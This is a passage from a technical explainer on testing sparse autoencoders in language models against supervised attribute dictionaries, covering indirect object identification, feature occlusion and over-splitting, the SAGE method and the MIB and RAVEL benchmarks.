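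The largest remaining gap is between task SAEs and SAEs trained on general text. The improved IOI scores all come from task SAEs, but people usually study language models with SAEs trained on broad collections of text. Makelov and colleagues also trained TopK SAEs on the training data of a small model that writes children's stories, and tested them on short stories about a child who loves an animal and a sport. Changing two to eight latents didn't reproduce the full effect of the supervised vectors for the animal or the sport. This suggests that a newer design doesn't make up for the broader training data, although the model and the task were also different.

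Task SAEs also did well on a second GPT-2 Small task, in which the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1715 to the year 17" with a later year. Exchanging two latents gave the right prediction 90% of the time, compared with 38% without an edit. These were ReLU SAEs, so the older design can be good enough when the training data is narrow and only one attribute has to change.

### Random directions as a control

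An edit chosen by a search might work even if the latents meant nothing, since the search can combine whatever directions are available. To check this, Makelov and colleagues trained task SAEs with decoders frozen at their random initial directions. The encoder could still learn when to activate each latent, but not which direction the latent added to the reconstruction.

The frozen SAEs were much worse at editing than ordinary task SAEs. This shows that the test can detect learned directions and that the ordinary task SAEs had learned some that mattered for IOI. But the frozen SAEs did about as well as the web-text SAEs, so on this task, training on 250 million web-text activations gave no more control than random directions did.

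The web-text SAEs had learned relevant features, since many of their latents had recognisable meanings on IOI prompts, but these features were not easy to use for control. The frozen SAEs had an important advantage because their encoders learned from IOI prompts and could adapt the activation of each random direction to the exact names and sentence patterns in the test. A fairer comparison would freeze the decoder of an SAE trained on web text.

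Random directions can come close to learned ones on other editing tests too. Korznikov and colleagues later found that SAEs with frozen decoders scored 0.49 on one such test, while fully trained ones scored 0.53.

### Matching latents to attribute values

The interpretability test compares the prompts on which a latent is active with the prompts that have some property, such as "IO is Mary". Makelov and colleagues described each latent by the property with the highest F1 score. They usually required a score of at least 0.8, which guarantees that precision and recall are both at least two-thirds.

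An SAE need not have one latent per attribute value, so the candidates included combinations:

- A single value, such as "S is John" or "the IO name comes first".
- A name together with its position, such as "IO is Mary and comes first".
- A union of up to 10 names, or up to 30 for the web-text SAEs.
- The usual gender of a name.

To form a union, Makelov and colleagues ranked the names by their individual F1 scores for the latent and tried the top name, the top two, and so on. Allowing unions makes a high score easier to reach, and they acknowledge that the list of candidates may be arbitrary. F1 is also a flawed measure because it ignores how strongly a latent is active and gives low scores to latents that are reliable but narrow. A latent with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.02 scores only about 0.04, even though it may be quite informative when active.

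Many latents had good descriptions, and these matched the known roles of the heads. Latents in the duplicate-token heads indicated the repeated name, those in the S-inhibition heads carried information about position, and those in the outputs of the name movers indicated particular IO names. The descriptions also added detail to the account of the circuit by showing that the name movers' keys mostly held positions and combinations of name and position, while their values mostly held names. This makes sense if the keys help find the right place in the sentence and the values supply the name to copy.

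The web-text SAEs had similar kinds of latents to the task SAEs, although only some of their latents were ever active on IOI prompts. In the output of name mover 9.9, one latent matched the name Ashley with an F1 of 0.95. Another matched a union of 23 names, 12 of which begin with E, with an F1 of 0.86. On ordinary web text, a latent for E-names was active just before words beginning with E and raised the logits of those words. Its role is therefore probably broader than a list of names suggests, even though such a list can describe it accurately on IOI prompts.

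A matching description doesn't show that the model uses the latent, so the researchers also intervened on the task SAEs. Keeping only latents with an F1 of at least 0.6 often preserved much of the model's performance, and removing those latents often destroyed much of it. The model's performance therefore depends in large part on latents that people can describe in terms of the attributes.

They also replaced the latents in the name movers' outputs with their values from a prompt with a different IO name. Replacing the latents with an F1 above 0.6 usually changed the answer to the new name. This worked significantly less well with thresholds of 0.7 and 0.8, so the clearest latents alone were not enough to change the answer. But when they kept the latents above 0.8 and replaced all the others, the model still gave the original name. The original name had an advantage in both cases, perhaps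 because the rest of the model was still processing the original prompt.

Finally, the researchers repeated the sparse control test, choosing latents by their F1 score for the old and new attribute values. In the first experiments with task SAEs, this method was not much worse than the free search. The web-text SAEs again needed many changes. In the later experiments, where the free search worked much better, *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task* reports that choosing latents by their meaning reduced performance by "a non-trivial amount". How well latents control the model is related to how readable they are, but the best latents for an edit are often not the ones with the clearest descriptions.

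### Feature occlusion

Makelov and colleagues noticed that an SAE can miss an attribute the model uses if a slightly stronger one is present in the same activation, which they call feature occlusion. It appears in the queries of name mover 10.0, which contain both the IO name and the S name. Ablating either name changes the logit difference by about 0.5, so the model uses both. Yet the task SAEs had latents for most IO names but very few S names.

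The researchers suspected poor settings at first, so they trained SAEs with up to 8,192 latents, penalties that varied by a factor of 100, and up to 100,000 training prompts, which is more than the number of possible combinations of IO, S and Pos. They counted a name as found if some latent matched it with an F1 of at least 0.5. At the best penalty, increasing the dictionary from 1,024 to 8,192 latents raised the share of IO names found from 81% to 85%, and the share of S names from 5% to 10%. No SAE found more than 22 of the 216 S names.

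The supervised vectors offered a possible explanation. In these queries, the IO vectors are a little longer than the S vectors. To test whether this matters, Makelov and colleagues subtracted a fraction $\alpha$ of the IO vector from every activation and trained new SAEs on the result:

$$a_\alpha = a - \alpha\, u_{\text{IO}}$$

As $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 1, the SAEs found fewer IO names and more S names. The information about S had been available all along, but the stronger IO features had kept the SAEs from representing it clearly. The researchers used the supervised dictionary both to score the SAEs and to weaken one attribute while leaving the others alone.

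The training loss gives some reason to expect this. Consider a single feature of length $n$, with no others active. Leaving it out adds $n^2$ to the loss. Giving it its own latent with activation $c$ instead adds $(n - c)^2 + \lambda c$, which is smallest at $c = n - \lambda/2$. Learning the feature therefore lowers the loss by up to $(n - \lambda/2)^2$. With $\lambda = 1$, this reduction is 6.25 for a feature of length 3 and 4 for one of length 2.5, so a modest difference in length becomes a larger difference in the incentive to learn the feature. This doesn't explain why an SAE with thousands of spare latents would leave out the shorter features altogether.

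A toy model reproduced part of the effect. The researchers drew one random vector for each IO name and one for each S name, scaled them to the average lengths of the real vectors, and created activations by adding one of each. SAEs easily learned a latent for every longer vector but had more trouble with the shorter ones. This difference appeared only at a strict F1 threshold of around 0.9, whereas in GPT-2 Small the effect was large even at 0.5. A difference in length can therefore cause some occlusion, but something else about the real activations probably makes it worse.

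Occlusion can mislead anyone who uses an SAE to find out what a component does. They would wrongly conclude from the latents for head 10.0 that its queries contain little information about the subject's identity. Adding latents hardly helps, and the reconstruction error doesn't show which attribute is missing.

### Over-splitting

An SAE can also have the opposite problem and use many latents for an attribute with only two values. In the same queries, the task SAEs often split Pos into ten or more latents. Each latent was active on a small set of prompts with the same order of names. These sets barely overlapped, and the researchers could find no clear meaning in how the prompts were divided.

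Splitting makes an attribute look less well represented than it is. If ten latents divide the ABB prompts equally, each has a recall of 0.1, so its F1 for ABB is at most 0.18 even with perfect precision. An edit can still work if the search picks the right latent for each prompt. This may be why the SAEs could control Pos although their latents were only weakly similar to the supervised Pos vectors.

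One possible cause is overfitting, where an SAE learns chance patterns in its training set. Makelov and colleagues compared SAEs trained from different random starting points and on different sets of prompts. The Pos latents were more similar across these SAEs than chance would predict, so overfitting can't be the whole explanation.

They then built a toy model in which splitting lowers the training loss. Each activation is a point in 100 dimensions, drawn from one of two round clouds centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$:

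$$x = \pm\mu + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_{100}), \qquad \|\mu\|_2 = 2$$

The only meaningful property is which cloud the point came from, and the clouds are far enough apart to identify the right one in over 95% of cases. The natural dictionary has two latents, one pointing to the centre of each cloud. An SAE with only two latents learns this dictionary for penalties between about 1 and 3.

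For comparison, the researchers built an untrained SAE with 1,000 latents. They drew its directions at random from the same two clouds and adjusted only their overall scale to the penalty. This SAE had a lower total loss than the best two-latent SAE at every penalty they tried, up to the point where the two-latent SAE was hardly ever active. More data wouldn't change this, because the random directions don't depend on a training set. When the researchers trained SAEs with many latents on the toy data, those SAEs also learned solutions with many active latents.

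This can happen because the random scatter contributes 100 of a point's average squared length of 104, and the centre contributes only 4. Two latents that point to the centres can account for almost none of the scatter, whereas a thousand random ones can account for a little of it. Doing so lowers the loss, even though the scatter means nothing.

The toy model shows that splitting can be optimal for the loss, but real activations aren't round clouds, so splitting in GPT-2 Small may have a different cause. Makelov and colleagues also point out that splitting isn't necessarily a failure, because the best sparse description of these activations may not contain Pos as a single feature.

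### Whether people chose the right attributes

People chose the attributes IO, S and Pos, so an SAE might score badly because its features match the ones the model uses more closely than these attributes do. Makelov and colleagues regard this as the central limitation of their method.

They answer partly that they had checked the attributes against the model before using them to judge any SAE. They also argue that people will want to control a model in terms they understand, so it is reasonable to ask whether a dictionary allows this, whatever its features are. Their main answer is the design of the tests. The tests that replace or delete reconstructions don't use the attributes, and the sparse control test uses them only to create the target prompt. The search can then choose any latents, whether or not they have a readable meaning, and different ones for each prompt.

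The later experiments support this design. Gated SAEs were better for editing than ReLU SAEs, but their latents were somewhat less similar to the supervised vectors, so scoring by similarity would have wrongly ranked the ReLU SAEs higher.

But the sparse control test still depends on the chosen attributes, because they determine what counts as a small edit. Suppose an SAE had learned the paired dictionary, in which each name has separate vectors for ABB and BAB. Changing Pos would then take two swaps, so the SAE would fail with a limit of two latents. With a limit of four, the edit would remove a weight of 1, which the test counts as overwriting the whole activation. If the researchers had used the paired attributes as the standard, the same SAE would have been perfect.

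*SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task* concedes that its search is "generous" to SAEs because it chooses latents separately for each prompt. The search also requires the real target activation, which an experimenter could insert directly without the SAE. A high score shows that the SAE's latents divide the activation in a way that allows small edits, but not that a fixed set of latents can change the name in any sentence. Choosing latents by F1 comes closer to testing for a fixed set, but it again assumes that latents should match the chosen attributes.

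The design therefore answers the simplest form of the objection, that an SAE shouldn't lose points just for dividing names differently than people do. But a different set of attributes might still have changed the ranking.

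## Supervised dictionaries for tasks whose circuit is not known

The tests on indirect object identification needed both a circuit that researchers had already mapped by hand and a separate SAE for each location in it, and few tasks have either. *SAGE*, by Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues, replaces the manual mapping with an automatic search and applies one residual-stream SAE to the outputs of many attention heads. The experimenter still has to choose the attributes and write prompts that vary them one at a time.

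### Finding the locations

The search is over edges, the connections from one component's output to a later component's input. To measure an edge's importance exactly, an experimenter runs the model on a clean prompt, replaces what the later component receives from the earlier one with its value on a corrupted prompt, and records the change in logit difference. This takes at least one run per edge, and GPT-2 Small has around 10,000 edges, according to *Beyond Patching* (2026).

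Attribution patching estimates all these effects together. The gradient of the logit difference $L$ with respect to an activation $e$ gives the effect of a small change in $e$, and a single backward pass through the model computes it for every edge. Multiplying it by the whole change gives the estimate

$$\Delta L \approx (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial e}\Big|_{\text{clean}}$$

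This is exact only if $L$ changes in a straight line. Suppose that $L = e^2$ and that $e$ goes from 0 to 2. The true change is 4, but the gradient at 0 is 0, so the estimate is 0. Venhoff and colleagues use the average of the gradients on the clean and corrupted prompts:

$$\Delta L \approx (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial e}\Big|_{\text{clean}} + \frac{\partial L}{\partial e}\Big|_{\text{corr}}\right)$$

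In the example the two gradients are 0 and 4, so the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4, which is right.

They average this score over 250 pairs of prompts that differ in one attribute, and repeat this for each attribute. They group edges that raise the logit difference separately from edges that lower it, so that edits within a group push the answer in the same direction. They search only edges between attention heads, starting at the last token that names an attribute, because the order of two names isn't known until the second one appears.

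The scores are estimates, so Venhoff and colleagues checked and filtered them using interventions. They took the top 300 edges in the smaller models and the top 1,600 in Gemma-2-2B, mean-ablated larger and larger subsets of each group, and kept the subset that changed the logit difference most. They dropped any group whose effect was below 60% of the average across groups.

### Computing the dictionaries

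At the remaining locations, they fit one vector per attribute value by least squares, using 10,000 prompts:

$$U^* = (C^\top C)^+ C^\top \tilde A$$

Each row of $\tilde A$ is the activation on one prompt minus the average activation. The matching row of $C$ has a 1 for every attribute value in the prompt and a 0 elsewhere, and the rows of $U^*$ are the vectors. The $+$ marks a pseudoinverse, which is necessary because the solution isn't unique. Adding a constant vector to every IO vector and subtracting it from every S vector leaves the reconstructions unchanged. It also leaves edits unchanged, because the constant cancels when one IO vector replaces another.

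Makelov and colleagues did not weight their vectors. For attributes that can be present to different degrees, Venhoff and colleagues fit a weight to each vector on each prompt:

$$\lambda^* = (V^\top V)^{-1} V^\top (a(p) - \bar a)$$

The columns of $V$ are the vectors for the prompt's attribute values. (The printed formula omits $\bar a$, presumably by mistake.) These weights make good reconstructions somewhat easier to get, since they are fitted to the same activation that the dictionary has to match. Edits still swap the unweighted vectors.

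### Applying a residual-stream SAE to one head

If a head writes a name into the residual stream, an SAE that reconstructs the stream well should have latents for that name. Venhoff and colleagues use this to reconstruct the output $h$ of a single head:

1. Encode the residual stream and note which latents are active.
2. Compute the alignment of each active latent's direction $f_i$ with the head's output, $\alpha_i = h \cdot f_i$.
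3. Keep the latents whose alignment is at least the average.
4. Discard their original activations and fit new coefficients by least squares, where the columns of $F$ are the directions kept:

$$c = (F^\top F)^{-1} F^\top h$$

As an invented example, take $h = (2, 1, 0.5)$ and three active latents:

| Latent direction | Activation in the residual stream | Alignment with $h$ | New coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
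| (1, 0, 0) | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.25 |
| (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.25 |
| (0, 0, −1) | 3.0 | −0.5 | dropped |

The average alignment is about 1.2, so the first two latents stay, and the reconstruction is (2, 1, 0). One of these latents was ten times as active as the other in the residual stream, but they have equal coefficients.

### Results on two tasks

For IOI in GPT-2 Small, the supervised dictionary scored above 0.95 on both sufficiency and necessity, and over 90% of its edits succeeded in every group of edges. Two SAEs trained on general text, with about 32,000 and 128,000 latents, did worse on both tests. Even 16 edits with these SAEs hardly affected the predictions when the target was the subject or the order of the names. The larger SAE improved with more edits in one of the IO groups but stayed well below the supervised dictionary. Makelov and colleagues also found poor control with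 their web-text SAEs.

The supervised scores are less impressive than they look because the task was small. The task used ten names, two training templates and one test template. There were only 360 distinct training prompts, so the 10,000 samples must have repeated them many times. The dictionary had 22 vectors for head outputs that span 64 dimensions, so it didn't need superposition, unlike the original IOI dictionaries.

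The second task was induction, which means continuing a pattern from earlier in the prompt. Its attributes are the token to predict (ind2), another token (ind1) and their order. With Mary as ind2 and John as ind1, one kind of prompt contains "Mary,John,Mary,John", then some filler, then "Mary,John,". The other contains "John,John,Mary,Mary", then filler, then "John,John,". The answer to both is "Mary". Nobody had mapped a circuit for this particular task.

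On GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, the supervised dictionaries scored above 0.9 on sufficiency and necessity, and over 80% of their edits succeeded. On the two smaller models, making more SAE edits helped mainly when the target was ind2 and made little difference for ind1 and the order. The SAEs did best on Gemma-2-2B. For the ind2 group in which predictions changed most, their success rate rose from 0% without edits to between 40% and 50% with 16 edits. An SAE with about 65,000 latents did better than one with 16,000. Two edits were enough in 25% of cases with the larger SAE and around 5% with the smaller one.

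Venhoff and colleagues also observed frequent prediction flips, where the model's predicted next token changes. Flips make the editing test more informative than it was for S in the original IOI tests, but the new token isn't always a name. On IOI, changing the subject in one group made GPT-2 Small predict a general word such as "the". Venhoff and colleagues suspect that the edit weakened the signal against the subject without redirecting it to another name. An edit succeeds if it leads to the same token as the real counterfactual activation, so a dictionary edit that reproduces "the" counts as a full success, even though it doesn't show that the dictionary can control which name the model predicts.

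Their sufficiency score has a smaller flaw, which is that it can be high even when the reconstruction favours the wrong name. The score divides $|L_{\text{reconstruction}} - L_{\text{mean}}|$ by $|L_{\text{clean}} - L_{\text{mean}}|$, where each $L$ is an average logit difference. If the clean value is 3 and mean ablation gives 1, a reconstruction that gives 2.9 scores 0.95, but so does one that gives −0.9. Because the edits succeeded, this flaw probably doesn't explain the supervised scores.

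### What the refitted scores measure

The refit uses only which latents the encoder turns on, not how strongly it activates them, so wrong strengths don't lower an SAE's score if it finds the right latents. The test therefore measures whether the active latents include useful directions for the head's output, which is a weaker property than representing that output correctly.

Fitting the coefficients doesn't guarantee success. GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so 30 directions unrelated to a head's output would capture only about 30/768, or 4%, of its squared length. The results also differ between SAEs, so the score must reflect something about the SAEs themselves. Venhoff and colleagues did not include a natural control, which would be to put an SAE with random decoder directions through the same procedure. This control would be especially useful because Korznikov and colleagues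 found that such SAEs came close to trained ones on other tests.

A low score is ambiguous too. The SAE learned to reconstruct the sum of many outputs, so if one head writes a name that another head cancels, the sum contains no name for the SAE to represent. The least-squares fit can also give two similar directions large coefficients of opposite sign. Together they reconstruct the output well, but removing either one moves the activation far from its target. Sparse edits may therefore fail because of the refit rather than the SAE. Ordinary SAE activations can't be negative, which limits this kind of cancellation. Comparing the refit with SAEs trained directly on the same head outputs would show how much the refit distorts the scores.

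The comparison between SAE sizes has a related problem. An SAE with more active latents (a higher L0) gives the refit more directions to use, but may also spread an attribute over more of them. To attribute the difference to size, the experimenter would have to compare SAEs with the same L0.

### How reliable the locations are

Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is only as good as attribution patching, which estimates effects from a single gradient. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared these estimates with exact patching on the five components with the largest true effects. The average error, as a share of the range of true effects, was 18% for IOI in GPT-2 Small and 17% in Gemma-2-2B, but 52% for recalling facts in Gemma-2-2B. Head 4.11, part of the known IOI circuit, had the seventh-largest true effect but only the 27th-largest estimated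 effect.

Such errors probably do limited harm on IOI, since a list of 300 edges can tolerate some misranking and the filter uses real ablations. Averaging two gradients should also help. Zhang and Wang show that the error is $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$ plus a usually smaller remainder, where $\delta$ is the change in the activation and $H$ contains the second derivatives of the output score. Averaging the gradients before and after the change would cancel this main term if nothing else changed. But SAGE takes the second gradient from a run on the corrupted prompt, where other activations have also changed, so the cancellation is incomplete.

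There is also direct evidence that different estimators choose different edges. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) compared seven configurations on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, including the two-gradient estimate. For IOI, the two-gradient circuit had an overlap of only 0.07 with the most typical circuit, where 1 means identical. These circuits had between 3 and 12 edges, so a few borderline choices affected the overlap far more than they would in a list of 300. Variation between prompts is a lesser worry. In the same study, the standard deviation of an edge's estimated effect often exceeded the mean, but if the two are equal, averaging over 250 independent pairs reduces the standard error to about 6% of the mean.

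Averaging can't show whether the locations apply to other wordings. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that different templates for the same task activate different circuits. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, the templates formed two groups whose circuits shared almost no edges. The three IOI templates in SAGE are nearly identical, and the test sentence differs from one of the training sentences only in the place and the object given. High scores on that sentence are weak evidence that the same vectors would work for IOI sentences in general.

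### Later work

Few researchers seem to have repeated the whole procedure on other tasks, but some have applied single steps of it to larger models. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a study of simulated legal testimony, describes 23 emotion vectors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which in effect form a mean feature dictionary for one attribute. The study used 125 stories per emotion, spread evenly over 25 topics, which keeps emotion and topic independent. Its purpose was to analyse testimony, not to score SAEs.

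A comparison on the same model favours vectors built from labels. In CLaS-Bench, a test of controlling the language in which a model answers, steering with differences between average residual-stream activations scored 84.5, while the same method applied to SAE latents scored 42.3. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey that discusses the result, cautions that the two setups also differed in which layers were available and how the experimenters selected them, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap.

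Labels can also be used to train the SAE itself. *AlignSAE* (2025) describes an SAE that first trains without labels and then learns to assign each of six known relations its own latent. In the deeper layers, the match between relations and latents becomes nearly one to one. This is useful for control, but the SAE is no longer independent of the labels, and that independence is what makes an unsupervised SAE worth testing against them.

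*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is the benchmark closest to a broader version of the test. It describes each task with a small causal model that has named variables, such as the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. Its supervised method, distributed alignment search (DAS), uses labels to learn a subspace where swapping values between inputs changes the chosen variable. *MIB* compares DAS with a trained mask that selects either SAE latents or plain coordinates of the residual stream. The scores below are the percentage of interventions that produce the output the causal model predicts, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

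| Variable | Model | DAS | Coordinates | SAE latents | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position, simple questions | Gemma-2-2B | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
| Answer position, simple questions | Llama-3.1-8B | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Answer position, science questions | Gemma-2-2B | 76 (88) | 63 (80) | 54 (70) | 43 (74) |
| Answer position, science questions | Llama-3.1-8B | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
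| Carried one in addition | Gemma-2-2B | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |
| Carried one in addition | Llama-3.1-8B | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

For answer position, SAE latents did worse than the coordinates they were meant to improve on. At the best layer, even copying the whole vector worked better. The addition results for Gemma-2-2B are not evidence against the SAE, because DAS did no better than chance either. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the model may not compute a carried one, or may represent it non-linearly. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that non-linear methods substantially improved the results for locating variables in a later competition on the benchmark. Linear vectors built from labels are therefore a demanding standard for current SAEs, but other methods that use labels can find more.

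## The RAVEL test of separating one entity's attributes

RAVEL (Resolving Attribute-Value Entanglements in Language Models) is a benchmark that tests whether a method can change one fact a model recalls about an entity without changing the others. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared an SAE with seven alternatives on Llama2-7B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers. The model has to recall from its training that Paris is in France, whereas in indirect object identification the prompt contains the answer. The test doesn't require a known circuit, because every intervention takes place at the entity's name.

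### Entities, prompts and splits

RAVEL has five types of entity, and every entity has a value for each attribute of its type:

| Entity type | Entities | Prompt templates | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 3,552 | 150 | Country, language, continent, time zone, latitude, longitude |
| Nobel laureate | 928 | 100 | Field, award year, birth year, country of birth, gender |
| Verb | 986 | 60 | Definition, past tense, pronunciation, third-person singular |
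| Physical object | 563 | 60 | Biological category, colour, size, texture |
| Occupation | 799 | 50 | Duty, industry, work location, gender bias |

Huang and colleagues chose attributes that vary in how closely they are related. A city's country determines its continent, but not the reverse. Latitude and longitude are only weakly related, but both are numbers.

An attribute prompt is written to be completed with an attribute's value, as in "Paris is in the continent of". Some attribute prompts use a data format such as JSON or start with a few solved examples. An entity prompt, taken from Wikipedia, only mentions the entity, as in "Tokyo is a large city". When the question comes after the name, the model processes the name first, so the activation there has to carry the information needed for any question that might follow.

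Huang and colleagues kept the entities and templates on which Llama2-7B was most accurate, because failing to change a fact that the model gets wrong isn't evidence against a method. This left 2,800 entities, with an average accuracy between 94.3% and 97.1% depending on the entity type. They counted latitudes and longitudes as correct if they were within two degrees of the true value.

RAVEL splits its data in two ways. The Entity setting uses half of the entities for training, a quarter for tuning and a quarter for testing, with the same templates in all three groups. The Context setting splits the templates in the same proportions and uses the same entities in all three groups. The Entity setting is harder for attributes with many values. Linear probes had nearly perfect accuracy on new templates for every attribute. On new entities, their accuracy was 96% for a city's continent, 1% for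 a laureate's birth year and zero for a verb's past tense, which is different for every verb.

### From one intervention to a score

Suppose a method has picked out a part of the activation that is supposed to represent a city's country. RAVEL tests that part with an interchange intervention at a chosen layer, on the last token of the city's name. For example, the intervention might replace the country part of the activation for "Paris" with the value it has for "Tokyo" in the source prompt "Tokyo is a large city". The model should then complete "Paris is in the country of" with "Japan", but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

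The Cause score is the success rate on questions about the target attribute, where the answer should change to the source entity's value. The Isolation score is the success rate on the other attributes, where the answer should stay the same. For a target attribute $A$ from a set $\mathcal{A}$,

$$\text{Isolation}(A) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}| - 1} \sum_{B \neq A} P(\text{the answer about } B \text{ stays correct})$$

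$$\text{Disentangle}(A) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{Cause}(A) + \text{Isolation}(A)\big)$$

Here are some invented results for a country edit, with two pairs of cities and only three attributes:

| Edit | Question | Desired answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo into Paris | Country | Japan | Japan |
| Tokyo into Paris | Language | French | Japanese |
| Tokyo into Paris | Continent | Europe | Europe |
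| Lima into Cairo | Country | Peru | Egypt |
| Lima into Cairo | Language | Arabic | Arabic |
| Lima into Cairo | Continent | Africa | Africa |

The country changed in one of two cases, so Cause is 0.5. The language stayed the same in one of two cases and the continent in two of two, so Isolation is (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75. The Disentangle score is the average of Cause and Isolation, 0.625. RAVEL averages this score over the attributes of each entity type, and then over the five types.

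### What trivial edits score

An edit that does nothing has a Cause score of about zero, but its Isolation score is as high as the model's accuracy. Huang and colleagues don't report scores for such an edit, but the model's average accuracy across the five types is 95.4%, which implies a Disentangle score of about 48 out of 100.

A Disentangle score of about 50 is the starting point on this benchmark, because an edit can reach it while almost never changing the attribute it is supposed to change. In the detailed results, a binary mask for laureates' birth years had a Cause of 0.3 and an Isolation of 98.6, for a Disentangle score of 49.5. Another for the size of objects had a Cause of 2.0 and an Isolation of 98.0, for a Disentangle score of 50.0.

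Replacing the whole activation should also score about half, for the opposite reason. Suppose that the two entities always have different values, and that after the replacement a share $c$ of answers match the source entity, a share $b$ match the original entity and a share $o$ match neither. The edit is the same whichever attribute is the target, so its average Cause is $c$ and its average Isolation is $b$:

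$$\text{Disentangle} = \frac{c + b}{2} = \frac{1 - o}{2} \le \frac{1}{2}$$

The same limit applies to any edit that treats all attributes alike. Full replacement scored 40.5 in the Entity setting, so $o$ must be about 0.19, meaning that roughly a fifth of the answers were right for neither entity. The true fraction is probably higher, because some pairs of entities have values in common, which makes Isolation easier. One likely reason for these wrong answers is that a name can span several tokens and the edit replaces only the last, so the model may receive a mixture of two names.

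### How each method chooses what to swap

All the methods turn an activation into a list of components, choose some of them for each attribute, swap those for the source entity's, and turn the result back into an activation. For the methods that choose a subspace, the swap is

$$a_{\text{edited}} = a + W^\top W (a' - a)$$

where $a$ is the activation for Paris, $a'$ is the one for Tokyo, and the rows of $W$ are perpendicular directions of length 1. The edit gives the activation Tokyo's position along those directions and leaves everything perpendicular to them unchanged.

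Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. Neither PCA nor the SAE uses labels to find its components, so Huang and colleagues used a linear probe to choose the ones for each attribute. They trained the probe to predict the attribute, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero, and swapped the components whose weights remained above a threshold.

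The SAE's decoder doesn't reconstruct activations perfectly, so the answers can get worse even when every latent keeps its value. The other methods don't have this problem because they can recover the exact activation from their components.

The adversarial probe uses labels to find a subspace. A classifier $\theta$ tries to predict the attribute from what remains of the activation after removing the subspace, while $W$ adapts to make it fail:

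$$\min_\theta \max_W \ \text{CE}\big(\theta^\top (I - W^\top W)\,a,\ A_E\big)$$

CE is the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the prediction gives the right value $A_E$ a high probability. The subspace whose removal makes the linear classifier fail contains the information the classifier needs, but the model may not use that information in the same way.

The remaining methods use labels of a different kind. They run the edited model during training and adjust the edit until the model gives the desired answer. A binary mask chooses individual coordinates of the activation. It starts with a soft choice for each coordinate,

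$$a_{\text{edited}} = (1 - \sigma(m/T)) \circ a + \sigma(m/T) \circ a'$$

where $m$ contains one trainable number per coordinate, $\sigma$ maps each to a value between 0 and 1, and $\circ$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The temperature $T$ falls during training, which pushes every choice towards on or off. A penalty on $m$ keeps the number of swapped coordinates small.

DAS trains the directions in $W$, so it isn't restricted to the original coordinates. This helps when an attribute is spread over several of them. Suppose an invented activation has two numbers, with the country along (0.6, 0.8) and the language along (−0.8, 0.6). If Paris has the value 1 for both attributes and Tokyo has −1 for both, their activations are (−0.2, 1.4) and (0.2, −1.4). Swapping along the country direction gives (−1.4, −0.2), which has Tokyo's country (−1) and Paris's language (1). No mask can do this,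 because swapping only the second number gives (−0.2, −1.4), where both the country (−1.24) and the language (−0.68) have Tokyo's sign, and swapping only the first number changes neither sign.

Basic DAS and the basic mask train only for Cause. Huang and colleagues also introduced multi-task versions, which add a loss for every attribute that should stay the same:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{CE}(\text{edited answer about } A,\ A_{E'}) + \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}| - 1} \sum_{B \neq A} \text{CE}(\text{edited answer about } B,\ B_E)$$

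Here $E$ is the original entity and $E'$ is the source entity. The multi-task versions are therefore trained to do what RAVEL measures, and only the entities or templates are new in the test.

### Results on Llama2-7B

Huang and colleagues intervened at layer 16 for cities and layer 7 for the other types. These are the Disentangle scores:

| Method | Use of labels | Entity | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
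| Full replacement | None | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | To select components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE | To select latents | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe | To find a subspace | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Binary mask | To train the edit | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Multi-task binary mask | To train the edit | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | To train the edit | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | To train the edit | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The SAE scores 7 to 8 points higher than full replacement, but about the same as no intervention. Even multi-task DAS closes only about a quarter of the gap between the no-intervention score and 100 in the Entity setting, and about a third in the Context setting.

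The SAE's average combines different kinds of failure. For new cities, its language edits had an Isolation of 91.8 but a Cause of 5.0, so they had little effect. Its country edits had a Cause of 70.0 but an Isolation of 40.4, so they usually changed the country and often changed other attributes too. Its score for occupations was 41.1, well below the do-nothing score. Decoding errors may account for part of this.

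These results are weak evidence about SAEs in general. Huang and colleagues trained a small ReLU SAE for each entity type, with 16,384 latents, on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences. They selected its latents with a probe, which can't show whether later layers use a latent, but selected the mask's coordinates by testing their effect on the model. The comparison therefore mixes the quality of the dictionary with the quality of the selection. Later tests on RAVEL use larger SAEs and trained masks to reduce both problems.

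The gain from multi-task training comes entirely from Isolation. In the Entity setting, the two versions of DAS scored as follows:

| Entity type | DAS: Cause | DAS: Isolation | Multi-task DAS: Cause | Multi-task DAS: Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 73.0 | 51.3 | 57.1 | 89.8 |
| Nobel laureate | 36.6 | 74.3 | 34.0 | 87.6 |
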